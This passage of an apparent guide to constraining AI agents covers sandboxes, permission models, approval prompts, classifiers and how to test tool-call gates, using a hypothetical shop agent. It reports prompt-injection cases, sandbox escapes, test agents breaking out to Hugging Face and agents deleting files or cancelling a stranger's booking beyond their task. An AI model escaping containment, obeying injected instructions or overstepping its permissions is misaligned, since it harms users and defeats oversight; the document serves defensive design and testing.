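Suppose the manager asks the agent to tidy the `exports` folder, and the agent's program deletes the June reports along with the duplicates. The host can list the deletions before applying them to the real folder, and the manager can reject the deletions.

Sandlock's default method sends file operations through the supervisor. The Redis test used only the fixed rules, so it does not measure the overhead this adds. Large software builds open thousands of files, so a company that runs them should time a build before switching this feature on.

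Only file changes are reversible. Discarding the program's files would not recall an email it had sent. Wang and Zheng suggest that a future version could hold outgoing web requests until the host commits the job. This would work for a notification that needs no reply, but a program that must read a reply before continuing would be stuck.

### SideKernel and how many developers use a sandbox

SideKernel, which Prasakis built for Macs, runs all of Claude Code inside a microVM. Typing `sidekernel` starts a new virtual machine with access to the current folder. The agent can still change or delete anything in that folder. To use a file from elsewhere on the Mac, the agent has to ask, and the user approves the request outside the sandbox.

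In SideKernel, a small proxy on the Mac holds the user's Claude credentials and adds them to the agent's requests, so the virtual machine doesn't need to keep them. A network switch blocks all outgoing traffic except to Anthropic's model service, and only the user can approve turning the network back on. SideKernel doesn't yet let the user allow other addresses one by one, and it doesn't log the addresses the agent contacts.

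Before building it, Prasakis surveyed 80 people, of whom 68 used coding agents:

| Use of a sandbox | Coding-agent users |
|---|---|
| Current | 26 (38%) |
| Former | 7 (10%) |
| Never | 35 (51%) |

Of the 35 who had never used a sandbox, 60% had never considered it, and about a quarter thought the extra security was not worth the effort. The 33 current and former users most often complained about networking and about having to set up their tools again, with eight mentions each. Seven found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox.

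Prasakis calls the survey informal. Respondents came from his professional contacts, a start-up community in Zurich and forums at Georgia Tech, and a third of them worked in security. Developers in general may well use sandboxes less. But 38% of the agent users worked with Codex, which applies a sandbox by default, so some may have used a sandbox without knowing it.

Prasakis then compared SideKernel with four other microVM sandboxes on 23 features, such as whether installed software survives a restart. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each had 19, and the other three had 12 each. Prasakis chose the features and developed one of the products, and the comparison covers convenience much more than resistance to attack. Convenience still matters for security, because users may switch off a sandbox that is inconvenient.

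### Defaults in current coding agents

Most developers will get whatever sandboxing their agent provides. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents as of July 2026. Codex and Google's Gemini CLI come with sandboxes for several operating systems, and Claude Code offers an optional one. Mistral Vibe, Hermes, OpenCode and Pi include no operating-system sandbox.

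Program size does not explain the difference, since Hermes and OpenCode are both large. Hermes can run commands in separate environments, but on the user's own machine it relies on approval rules and on patterns that match dangerous commands. OpenCode parses each command to decide whether to ask the user. Pi's developers deliberately left out a sandbox, arguing that a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary."

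Rombaut (2026) reported in *Inside the Scaffold* that agent designs converge on how they isolate execution. The study covered 13 open-source agents, many of them built for a benchmark, and excluded Claude Code. The products that Barbaste and colleagues later examined, however, differ enough that a developer who switches agents could go from a strict sandbox to none.

The vendors' current documentation agrees with Barbaste and colleagues on Codex and Claude Code. These are the defaults for shell commands on the user's own machine:

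| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on at first use | Yes | No |
| Writing | The workspace, except folders such as `.git` and `.codex` | The working folder, a temporary folder and any the user has added, except protected paths |
| Reading | Most of the machine | Most of the machine, including common credential files |
| Network | Off | Through a proxy whose list of permitted sites starts empty |

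The right-hand column applies only after the user turns on Claude Code's sandbox. On Windows, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless the user installs Claude Code in WSL2, a Linux system that runs inside Windows.

Codex also has a stricter mode, which requires approval for edits and commands, and a full-access mode, which OpenAI says removes the limits on both files and the network. The deletions that Sottiaux described happened mainly with full access. OpenAI does not let its own staff use full-access mode, and when they use Codex, it needs approval before contacting an unfamiliar site.

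Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. Its file-editing tools, web tools, hooks, mods and local MCP servers run outside it. If the user blocks sandboxed commands from reading a folder, the agent's Read tool can still open the folder unless a permission rule also blocks it. Claude can also ask to rerun a failed command without the sandbox, though a stricter setting turns this off. Anthropic suggests running the whole agent in a container or a virtual machine to cover everything with one boundary.

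### NVIDIA's required and recommended controls

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, whose job is to attack AI systems and find their weaknesses, treats three controls as mandatory for coding agents and recommends six more:

| Control | Status | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Block connections except to known-good addresses | Required | Theft of data, and remote control of the machine |
| Block writing outside the workspace | Required | Planted files that run later |
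| Block all changes to the agent's configuration files | Required | New hooks or tool servers that run outside the sandbox |
| Block reading outside the workspace | Recommended | Searches for secrets and for ways to attack |
| Put the code editor and everything it starts in the sandbox | Recommended | Routes through hooks, skills and tool servers |
| Use a separate kernel | Recommended | Attacks on flaws in the host's kernel |
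| Ask for approval each time an action breaks the isolation rules | Recommended | Later abuse of an earlier approval |
| Supply only the secrets that the current task needs | Recommended | Theft of the user's other credentials |
| Delete and rebuild the sandbox regularly | Recommended | A build-up of secrets and old code |

NVIDIA puts its file rules in order of precedence. A company-wide list of forbidden files comes first, and no user can approve an exception to it. The agent can then read and write freely in its workspace, except for configuration files. A short list permits specific exceptions elsewhere, and anything else needs a person's approval.

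The list comes from the team's experience, and NVIDIA publishes no measurements of how much each control helps. The list is still useful for judging the defaults. For shell commands, the sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code come close to meeting all three required controls. Both fall short of the recommendations because they let commands read most of the machine and they share the host's kernel.

### Effects that continue outside the sandbox

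Permission to contact a service gives the agent access to everything the service can do. Anthropic learned this when an outside researcher reported a flaw in Claude Cowork that let hidden instructions in a user's file make Claude upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The virtual machine worked as designed but didn't block the upload, because the files went to Anthropic's own address, which was on the permitted list so that Cowork could reach the model.

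Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token, so an attacker's credentials no longer work. Any sandbox that allows connections to the model's address, as SideKernel does, needs an equivalent check. The services an agent uses also need their own checks. The Coalition for Secure AI cites a personal agent that cancelled a stranger's gym booking. The booking service never checked whose reservation it was, so the agent could cancel it without having to escape a sandbox.

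An agent can also cause effects outside the sandbox through the files it changes. OpenAI gives the example of a code formatter installed inside a project. If an agent alters the formatter and the user's editor runs it on every save, the altered code runs outside the sandbox with the user's access. The project's change history may not show the alteration because developers usually exclude installed packages from it. A company can reduce this risk by making installed packages read-only for the agent, or by reinstalling them from a trusted source before anything outside the sandbox runs them.

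Other products have this problem too. Ziv Karliner, who heads Pillar Security, writes in SC Media that his researchers presented seven case studies of sandbox escapes in popular coding tools. In all of them, trusted software outside the sandbox interacted with the restricted agent in a way that broke the boundary. Karliner's company sells protection for AI systems, but OpenAI's own example has the same structure. Anyone auditing a sandbox should therefore list the programs that open, run or import its output.

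A sandbox cannot undo some effects, such as a payment. Suppose the shop let a sandboxed program contact the payment provider, and the program sent a customer a $70 refund and then crashed. Discarding the program's file changes would restore the shop's files but would not return the money. If the program had recorded the refund in one of those files, the record would disappear, and the next run might pay the customer again.

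The shop should therefore keep payments out of `run_command`. A program in the sandbox can list refunds that appear due, and the agent can request each one through `issue_refund`, where the gate checks it. Karliner likewise recommends authorising payments separately and having the tools and credentials enforce this, not just the prompt.

### Whether a sandbox is enough

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reports that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green discusses what this and similar incidents at Anthropic and Google mean for containment. He says he is mostly refereeing other people's arguments, and security specialists disagree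 about whether sandboxing is enough.

The strongest argument for relying on sandboxes is that a kernel or a virtual machine enforces the same limits whatever the model tries to do. If a sandbox fails, the fault may lie in its construction. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the head of the software company Coder, takes this view, arguing that many sandboxes lack ordinary network controls and separated privileges, and that the July incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured one. The claim about the incident can't be tested, but Anthropic's experience offers some support. The established isolation software in its products, including gVisor and the virtual-machine software, proved dependable, and the part that failed was a proxy Anthropic wrote itself.

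Some models can now find flaws in the isolation software too, which is the strongest argument against relying on it. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a test by the security company Trail of Bits in which GPT-5.6-Cyber broke out of a virtual machine often enough to remove the tester's doubts. The tester concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has "too much attack surface", or too many parts that an attacker can try to exploit. Even a virtual display is one such part. A microVM has fewer of them, which should make an escape harder, but the software that runs it can still contain flaws.

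The amount of protection needed therefore depends on the model and on what the sandbox contains. The parcel-counting program needs no network access or secrets, and only a single number leaves its sandbox. Operating-system restrictions or a microVM should be adequate for an ordinary support agent. A company testing a model that can discover new security flaws should assume that the model may escape. It should run the tests on separate machines that hold nothing valuable, and have staff who watch the alerts and can immediately cut off the model's credentials and connections.

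## Choosing between runtime constraints and permissions

Checks and sandboxes limit what a call can do, whoever makes it, while a permission model determines whether a given agent, acting for a given person, may make the call at all. For example, a refund can have the right amount, format and recipient even though only a supervisor is allowed to send it.

### Five permission models

An *allow list* names the calls that may run, and a *deny list* names those that may not. Claude Code also has a middle setting that asks the user. A rule can cover a whole tool or a pattern, such as any shell command that starts with `git`. Lists add little overhead and are predictable, but a pattern can express only part of what people want to forbid. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) gives the example of "never commit secrets". A permission pattern can match a command or a file's location, but it does not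 inspect the file's content.

A *role* is a set of permissions that comes with a job. The shop's support agent could refund up to $50, and its supervisors could refund more. The shop can enforce a role by issuing limited credentials. If the payment provider restricts the agent's key to refunds, the agent cannot use that key to pay a supplier.

A *capability* is a credential that authorizes a particular action. The shop could issue one for a single refund of up to 7000 cents on order `A-1042`, valid until 6 pm. The service that receives it checks that it is genuine, has not been used and matches the request. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a control system for companies' agents, uses signed grants tied to an exact resource and parameters. Its tests include changing the resource or parameters after the grant is issued, and sending two simultaneous requests with the same grant.

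With *human approval*, the host pauses until a person accepts or rejects the call. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen had human approval, 16 let users set boundaries, such as permitted folders, and 14 let users write policies.

The fifth model replaces the person with a *classifier*, a model that decides whether each call may run. Claude Code's auto mode works this way. Anthropic introduced it in March 2026 as an optional preview, and by November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

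### Three bad calls

Suppose the shop's agent makes three bad calls:

1. **A mistyped refund.** The shop owes a customer $70, and the agent requests 700000 cents, or $7,000.
2. **A valid refund to the wrong person.** Two customers each received a broken $30 mug. The one in the conversation wants her money back, while the other is waiting for a new mug. The agent refunds the other customer's order. The amount is correct and fits within the $40 left in the budget.
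3. **An unknown script.** The agent asks to run `tidy.py`, which it found on the server and nobody at the shop has read.

| Defence | $7,000 refund | Refund to the wrong person | Unknown script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow and deny lists | Runs if the list permits `issue_refund` by name | Runs for the same reason | Stops if the list names each permitted script, but runs if it allows every `python3` command |
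| Role and limited credential | Stops if the key has a lower cap | Runs, because the role covers every customer's orders | Runs with whatever access the agent's account has |
| Capability | Stops, because the grant is for $70 | Stops, because the grant names the other order | Stops unless someone has issued a grant for this script |
| Human approval | Stops if the reviewer notices the amount | Stops if the prompt shows whose order it is and the reviewer compares the names | Depends on a guess, because the prompt shows only the script's name |
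| Classifier | Probably stops if the conversation mentions $70 | May stop if the conversation contains the right order number | May stop if the classifier has seen the script's contents |
| Validation | Stops at the $100 limit | Stops only if a rule compares the order's owner with the customer in the conversation | Can confirm which script it is but not what it will do |
| Clamping | Pays $40, which is neither the requested amount nor the amount owed | Runs unchanged, because $30 is within the range | Has no value to change, apart from a time limit |
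| Sandboxing | Has no effect, because the refund tool runs outside the sandbox | Has no effect for the same reason | Runs, but can damage only what the sandbox exposes |

Capabilities stop both refunds because someone has already worked out how much to refund on each order. The shop would have to issue each grant from its records, because a grant that the host created from the agent's request would contain the agent's mistake.

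### What only a permission can settle

A range check treats a $150 refund the same whether a supervisor or a support agent requests it. But whether a call is permitted sometimes depends entirely on facts outside its arguments. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) builds a benchmark of written scenarios, each of which keeps the request, the policy and the effect the same across contexts and changes only the evidence of authorisation. In one context the requester might hold an active grant, and in another a colleague might have handed them the task. Both would make the request lawful, so a checker that accepts only one of them also fails.

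A request can be validly authorized and still have an undesirable effect, as one of *KedgeFlow*'s tests shows using a deliberately permissive policy. The $30 refund for the second mug is such a case if the agent's role covers both orders.

People can also judge cases that nobody wrote a rule for. Suppose the customer's sister paid for the order and has since closed her card account. A records rule would allow a refund only to the original card, but a supervisor could phone the sister, check her identity and arrange a bank transfer. Wang and colleagues argue that no model, however capable, can supply information the user never gave it, so some decisions have to go back to a person.

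Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about such decisions and then surveyed 115. Practitioners considered an action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. They also want users to be able to reject a whole approach, because an agent denied one command may try the same thing with another.

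### What happens when people see too many prompts

Human approval works only if the person reads the request. In Zhong and colleagues' study of 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, failures in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files. Some reports involved both problems.

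These numbers show two problems, and reducing the number of prompts fixes only one of them. A user who sees a single request to run `python3 setup.py` still can't tell what is in the file. The numbers don't measure how often approval fails, since people rarely publish a report when a prompt prevents an accident.

Anthropic earlier found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. A plan describes a whole approach, which may be easier to judge than a single command.

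A more direct test used 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, a research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so people might be more careful on their own projects. The lack of risk less easily explains why refusals fell during a session.

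Many users respond to permission prompts by granting permanent permission. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) questioned 16 people before a study of a consent system called ConLeash. Thirteen said they used "Always Allow" to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. The sample is tiny, but a much larger count from Anthropic also suggests that permanent permissions are common. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. About 5% of users allowed every command, and another 43% allowed a program such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell can.

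### Asking less often

Sandboxing can remove many permission prompts, because the host needs to ask only when a command tries to leave the sandbox. *Beyond permission prompts*, which Anthropic published on 20 October 2025, reports 84% fewer prompts with sandboxing in the company's internal use of Claude Code. Anthropic does not give the number of users or sessions, or explain how it made the comparison. The figure does not measure how much damage the sandbox prevented or whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

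Standing rules are another way to ask less, but they may not make people stricter. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. Participants used one of three systems:

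| System | Unrequested actions blocked | Average number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model flags the actions to approve | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| Write rules in advance (allow, ask or never) | 39.6% | 10.9 |

The people who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140, so most decisions came back to them during the task. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran. Yan's result is therefore weak evidence against firm rules, since participants wrote only 16 "never" rules. The difference between writing rules and approving every action was statistically reliable, but the difference between writing rules and using the model was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

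ConLeash, by Li and colleagues, is designed to narrow what a user permits by choosing "always". If an agent tries to search for a price list in `/project/sales`, the user can allow searches in that folder. A later search of the home directory prompts the user again, even though it uses the same tool. ConLeash describes each call by where it reads, where it sends data, how sensitive the data is and what effects it has. A new call runs without a prompt only if an earlier permission covers it in all four respects.

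In the 16-person study, participants granted lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and in 13.3% with ordinary prompts. Every lasting permission in ConLeash had a boundary, and the system allowed 41.9% of calls without asking again. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash.

Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers, containing 291 calls that went beyond an earlier permission. ConLeash detected 278 of them, ordinary "Always Allow" detected none, and Claude Code's auto mode stopped six. However, the study used ConLeash's own definition of going beyond a permission, and many of these calls may have been harmless. ConLeash is currently slow because a model takes about 4.7 seconds to describe each new call, although comparing the call with earlier permissions takes only milliseconds. If the description is wrong, ConLeash can fail to ask the user for permission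 when it should.

### A classifier that approves for the user

Auto mode scored low in that replay because it has a different purpose. Its classifier looks mainly for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. In one session, an agent with permission to work in one project deleted a folder in another, and auto mode allowed the deletion as an ordinary local file operation. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) notes that file operations Claude Code already allows inside the working folder skip the classifier.

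Auto mode does much better than a tired person on clearly dangerous commands. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands in the tester study, or 89%, and its rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of these sessions with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In tests by Apollo Research, a company that studies AI safety, the classifier missed 12% of deliberately difficult attacks, and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

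That is good enough to replace approvals that people click by reflex, but not to guarantee a spending limit. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. For the shop's $7,000 refund, comparing the amount with the limit takes less compute than running the classifier and never misses.

### Showing reviewers what earlier steps add up to

Some permission requests look harmless because the information needed to judge them is several steps back. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Text in a supplier's note tricks the agent into building a file, `report.csv`, from the full invoice data. The agent then asks permission to email that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the prompt gives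 the reviewer no reason to object.

The Cumulative Consent Ledger interface shows the user's original restriction, the exact action and a sentence describing what the action would complete. Here, the reviewer would see that the attachment contains raw invoice rows. The reviewer can also open the events behind that sentence. The information comes from a monitor that records which files the agent built from which others, not from the agent's own account.

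Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. Each person used one of four interfaces:

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Restriction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consent ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

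Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The log and the ledger contain the same facts. The adjusted difference between them was 7.9 percentage points in the ledger's favour, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points in its favour to 3.8 against it, so the ledger may be no better at stopping unsafe requests. When the violation depended on a link across several steps, reviewers approved seven of 30 requests with either interface.

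Even with the best interface, people approved almost a quarter of unsafe requests and took twice as long as they did with a short description. The shop could spend half a minute reviewing an unusual refund, but not every order lookup.

### Approving an exact effect

A careful reviewer can still approve the wrong thing if the agent writes the request. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, October 2026) sets two conditions for a meaningful approval. A hijacked agent must not be able to produce the approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action that runs.

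LeanGuard's single-use approvals already address the second condition. Kodathala and colleagues also control what the reviewer sees. Their gateway, ASU, runs on a separate machine from the agent and handles each risky call in four steps:

1. It converts the call to a standard form that includes every argument.
2. It builds an approval card from that form. Any explanation from the agent appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.
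3. The user approves on a phone, which signs a digital fingerprint of the call.
4. The gateway runs the call it stored in the first step, and the approval expires after one use.

The fingerprint is

> h = SHA-256(standard form of the call)

where SHA-256 is a function whose output changes if any argument changes. The signature covers h and the approval's own number, so it fits only that call and works only once.

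A user can also tick "allow similar". This permission fixes every argument except those explicitly allowed to vary, such as an amount up to a set maximum. Recipients, accounts and file paths always stay fixed, and the permission expires after a set time or number of uses, whichever comes first.

Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, to prove the single-use property and the link between approval and action. One assumption of the second proof is that the person decides from the trusted part of the card. In scripted tests, attempts to replace or repeat an approved action always succeeded when the approval did not name the action, and never succeeded with ASU.

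Another test covered lies about the pending action, using 609 combinations of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo. With a card in the agent's own words, 54% of attacks succeeded. With the trusted card, 3% succeeded when a simulated reviewer compared the card with the task. When the simulated reviewer believed the agent's explanation, the trusted card made no difference until the explanation was removed, which cut the success rate to 5%.

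Fifteen current language models then acted as reviewers. They refused 30% of attacks when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% with the trusted card. In one case, an email to the user's boss also went to a hidden recipient. All 15 models approved it based on the agent's description but refused it when they saw the card. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. The rate would have been about 2% without it.

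No people took part, so the results show what the card makes visible, but not how often a shop supervisor would notice it. An agent that sent many requests still got one approved in 45% to 60% of simulated trials, despite limits on how often it could ask. Approval also can't stop an action that the policy allows without it.

### Protecting the standing rules

In some systems, an answer to one permission prompt can also change the rules for later calls. *When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check at the point where the host applies and saves such changes. Every answer passes through that point, whether it comes from a dialog, an extension or a phone.

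Let R be the current rules, u(R) the rules after the proposed change, and M(R) the set of actions that R denies. The host accepts the change only if

> M(R) ⊆ M(u(R))

so every action that was denied before is still denied afterwards. A user can save "always allow" for an ordinary command, but an answer cannot remove a prohibition. If a sandbox takes its limits from the same rules, the host has to apply the test to those limits too. A change that fails causes the host to refuse the whole answer.

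A host that records who wrote each rule can be more flexible, letting an extension withdraw its own prohibitions but not the user's. Fei and colleagues' version of this check preserved the user's restrictions in every attack they ran and in 20,000 random simulations. It would affect about 0.1% of the 2,227 extensions they examined, so it should cause little disruption. Until hosts have such a check, the researchers advise keeping prohibitions in settings that only an administrator controls.

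### Combining the layers

A shop that wants to use several of these defences can add them in this order:

1. **Settle authority first.** Withhold tools the agent doesn't need, and give it a payment key that can only issue refunds and has a daily cap.
2. **Normalise and validate every call in code.** This stops the $7,000 refund, and a rule on ownership stops the refund to the wrong person.
3. **Clamp only where a smaller result is useful.** Searches qualify, but payments don't. A changed call has to pass every check again.
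4. **Run code in a sandbox.** Keep the payment key and the original records outside it.
5. **Send people the decisions that need them.** A supervisor should see a valid refund that exceeds the agent's authority, or a case the rules don't cover. Calls that validation has already rejected should not reach the supervisor.
6. **Tie the approval to the effect.** Show the amount, the order's owner and what the shop owes, taken from the call and the records. Then run that exact call, after checking the budget again.
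7. **Use a classifier where rules would be too numerous,** such as for a developer's shell commands. It can block a call or refer it to a person, but it should not be able to override a prohibition.

Validation and approval stop different calls. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026) illustrates this with a small test that sent 16 calls through each of three controllers. One had no checks and let every call through. A verifier given the correct verdicts blocked every invalid call but only half of the calls the user had declined, while a confirmation step blocked every declined call but only half of the invalid ones. The test shows only how the controllers route calls, because a real verifier would not always have the correct verdict.

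### When another layer adds little

A second layer helps only with the bad calls that the first one misses:

> P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two layers each miss 10% of bad calls, together they miss 1% only if their mistakes are unrelated. If they fail on the same calls, they still miss 10%.

In Anthropic's tester study, auto mode let 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of those. By a rough calculation, having the testers review what auto mode allowed would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. A supervisor who can see what the shop owes might do much better, because the classifier lacks that information.

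The gain also depends on the model. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned to test prompt injection, found that 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against recent Claude models with no permission checks, and none succeeded with auto mode, so its classifier had almost nothing to stop. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, automatic review reduced successful attacks from 19.03% to 5.83%.

Kodathala and colleagues found no measurable benefit from moving approval to a phone when the agent's own computer could already show a trusted approval card. They did not test a compromised computer display, the case where a phone should help. A shop that trusts its supervisors' computers could therefore start with the card.

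Sometimes a layer adds little because bad calls are rare. In Dhuri's experiment with coding agents, the agents rarely made a call that the gate had to deny, and no agent took a prohibited action in 30 runs of another task that had no gate. Such a gate is still worth keeping for a payment tool, because it adds only a few milliseconds and one missed call could be expensive. An approval prompt that people nearly always accept is a better candidate for removal, since each one makes them less likely to read the next.

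## Testing the constraints

Before the shop's agent issues real refunds, someone has to sign off the gate and the sandbox. A count of blocked attacks is not enough for that decision, because a gate that refuses every call also blocks every attack. LeanGuard came close to this when it gave agents no authority to change anything. The person signing off needs six measurements, taken on the same tasks with the gate on and off:

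| Measure | How to measure it | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that executed | Plant forbidden calls in a test system and count those that take effect | The payment provider's test records, matched to the gate's decisions |
| False blocks | Divide the legitimate calls that the gate refused by all legitimate calls | Each refused call, with a reviewer's verdict |
| Tasks completed | Count tasks that end with the right result and no forbidden call on the way | The database before and after |
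| Recovery after denial | Of the tasks with a denial, count those the agent still finishes by a permitted route | Every later call in the conversation |
| Added delay | Time each call from the end of the model's output to the gate's verdict | Both times, and whether the call ran |
| Altered calls that no longer did what was asked | Compare the result of each changed call with the customer's request | The request, the original call and the changed call |

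The shop should write down the results it will accept before it runs the tests. Someone who did not write the gate's rules should decide which test calls are forbidden, so that a mistake in a rule is not repeated in the test.

Most of these records can go in one log. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) specifies a log that contains each decision, the rules and reasons behind it, a hint for fixing the call, any changes and the time the gate took. The shop should add the arguments as the model wrote them, as the gate checked them and as the tool received them, so that an investigator can tell a model's error from one the host introduced. The log also needs the versions of the model, tools, host and rules, and the agent must not be able to edit it.

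### When most blocked calls are good ones

Suppose the agent makes 10,000 calls a day, of which 10 are bad. The gate catches 95% of bad calls and wrongly blocks 1% of good ones:

> Bad calls blocked: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
>
> Good calls blocked: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9

The gate stops about 10 bad calls and 100 good ones a day, so only about one block in eleven is justified. Spending half a minute reviewing each block would take a supervisor almost an hour a day, and people who get many review requests tend to stop reading them.

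Catching every bad call would stop only one more bad call every two days. Cutting the false-block rate from 1% to 0.1% would let through about 90 more legitimate customer requests a day. At the lower rate, about half of all blocks would be justified.

The gate is still far better than chance. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) compares its monitor with one that abstains at random just as often, and the shop can make the same comparison. Blocking 109 calls a day at random would stop one bad call about every nine days.

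Checking live traffic is a slow way to find the bad calls the gate misses. The gate lets one through every two days, out of nearly 20,000 calls it allows in that time. Someone who checked 100 randomly chosen allowed calls a day would need about 200 days, on average, to find one. The shop therefore has to plant bad calls in a test system.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the tester plants 300 forbidden calls and none executes. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

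> (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

If a constraint blocks every bad call in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. After 300 such trials the limit is about 1%, and at that rate an agent that makes 10 bad calls a day would get one through every ten days on average. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

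The trials also have to be independent. Sending the same ten calls 30 times each to a gate written in ordinary code amounts to ten trials, because the code always gives the same answer to the same call.

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) reports a test of a gate called SoundGate, in which its code and a formal model of its rules agreed on all 12 million random operations. Khan uses the rule of three to put the rate of disagreement below about one in four million, but this bound applies only to operations like those the test generated.

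An attacker who chose calls at random, with a 1% chance of success each time, would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts, and could then repeat whatever worked. Real attackers choose their calls deliberately and learn from each refusal, so *TACT-Bench* (2026) tests tool-using agents with conversational attacks that adapt.

The shop could show skilled testers its rules and the gate's refusals, then give them a week to try to get an unauthorised refund through. If they fail, the report should include how many people tried, how long they had and what information they were given. It should not present the result as a failure rate.

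### Pairing harmful cases with harmless ones

A good test for false blocks pairs each harmful case with a harmless one that looks much the same. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) built such pairs for 16 infrastructure operations. In one pair, an agent is about to promote a data snapshot when the record changes. The snapshot fails validation in the harmful version, while someone updates an audit field in the harmless one. Both changes increase the record's version number.

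They compared three guards, each of which checks something different just before the write:

| What the guard checks | Unsafe writes in the main test | Harmless changes that led to a block |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the system has changed | 0 | 100% |
| The record's version has not changed | 0 | 80% |
| The conditions for the action still hold | 0 | 0% |

A test with only harmful changes would have rated all three guards equal. The third guard was the best in this test, but it let through all five extra hazards that its conditions did not mention. The second guard was reliable only when the host supplied the version number it had recorded. When Zheng and colleagues instead used the version number the model wrote in its call, unsafe writes went through in 4.9% of decisions, because some models wrote a wrong number that happened to match the changed record.

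For the shop, one pair of tests could start with a $70 refund on an order. In the harmless version, a colleague adds a note to the order before the payment, and the gate should allow the refund. In the harmful version, the returns desk lowers the amount owed to $50 before the payment, and the gate should stop the refund.

Testers should count affected tasks as well as denials. *AGATE* (2026) reports denials in six of 11 harmless scenarios, but this is not a rate of failed tasks, since an agent can sometimes finish after a denial. One of the eight denials also applied its rule correctly. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents in restricted environments. Trials that hit the network block recorded 10.5 denials on average, compared with 1.4 for a block on privileges. The agents kept retrying the network, so a team that counted only denials could greatly overestimate how much work its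 network rule was blocking.

A test set can also miss false rejections if it contains only clear-cut cases. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) reports no false rejections in 1,000 simulated trials, but states that some should be expected in real use because the simulation separated authorised from unauthorised actions so clearly. The shop's test set should include awkward but legitimate requests, such as a second partial refund on the same order.

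### The Policy-First Tooling experiment

In March 2026, Sigdel and Baral measured how stricter rules affect safety and the amount of work completed. Their system, Policy-First Tooling, checks each tool call against a policy. They replayed recorded sequences of calls through simulated tools, without a language model. A program made some calls unsafe, at a configured rate of 20%, and made some tools fail.

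Five sets of tasks, five policies, three levels of tool failure and three random seeds gave 225 runs, or 45 for each policy:

| Policy | Unsafe calls blocked | Legitimate calls blocked | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
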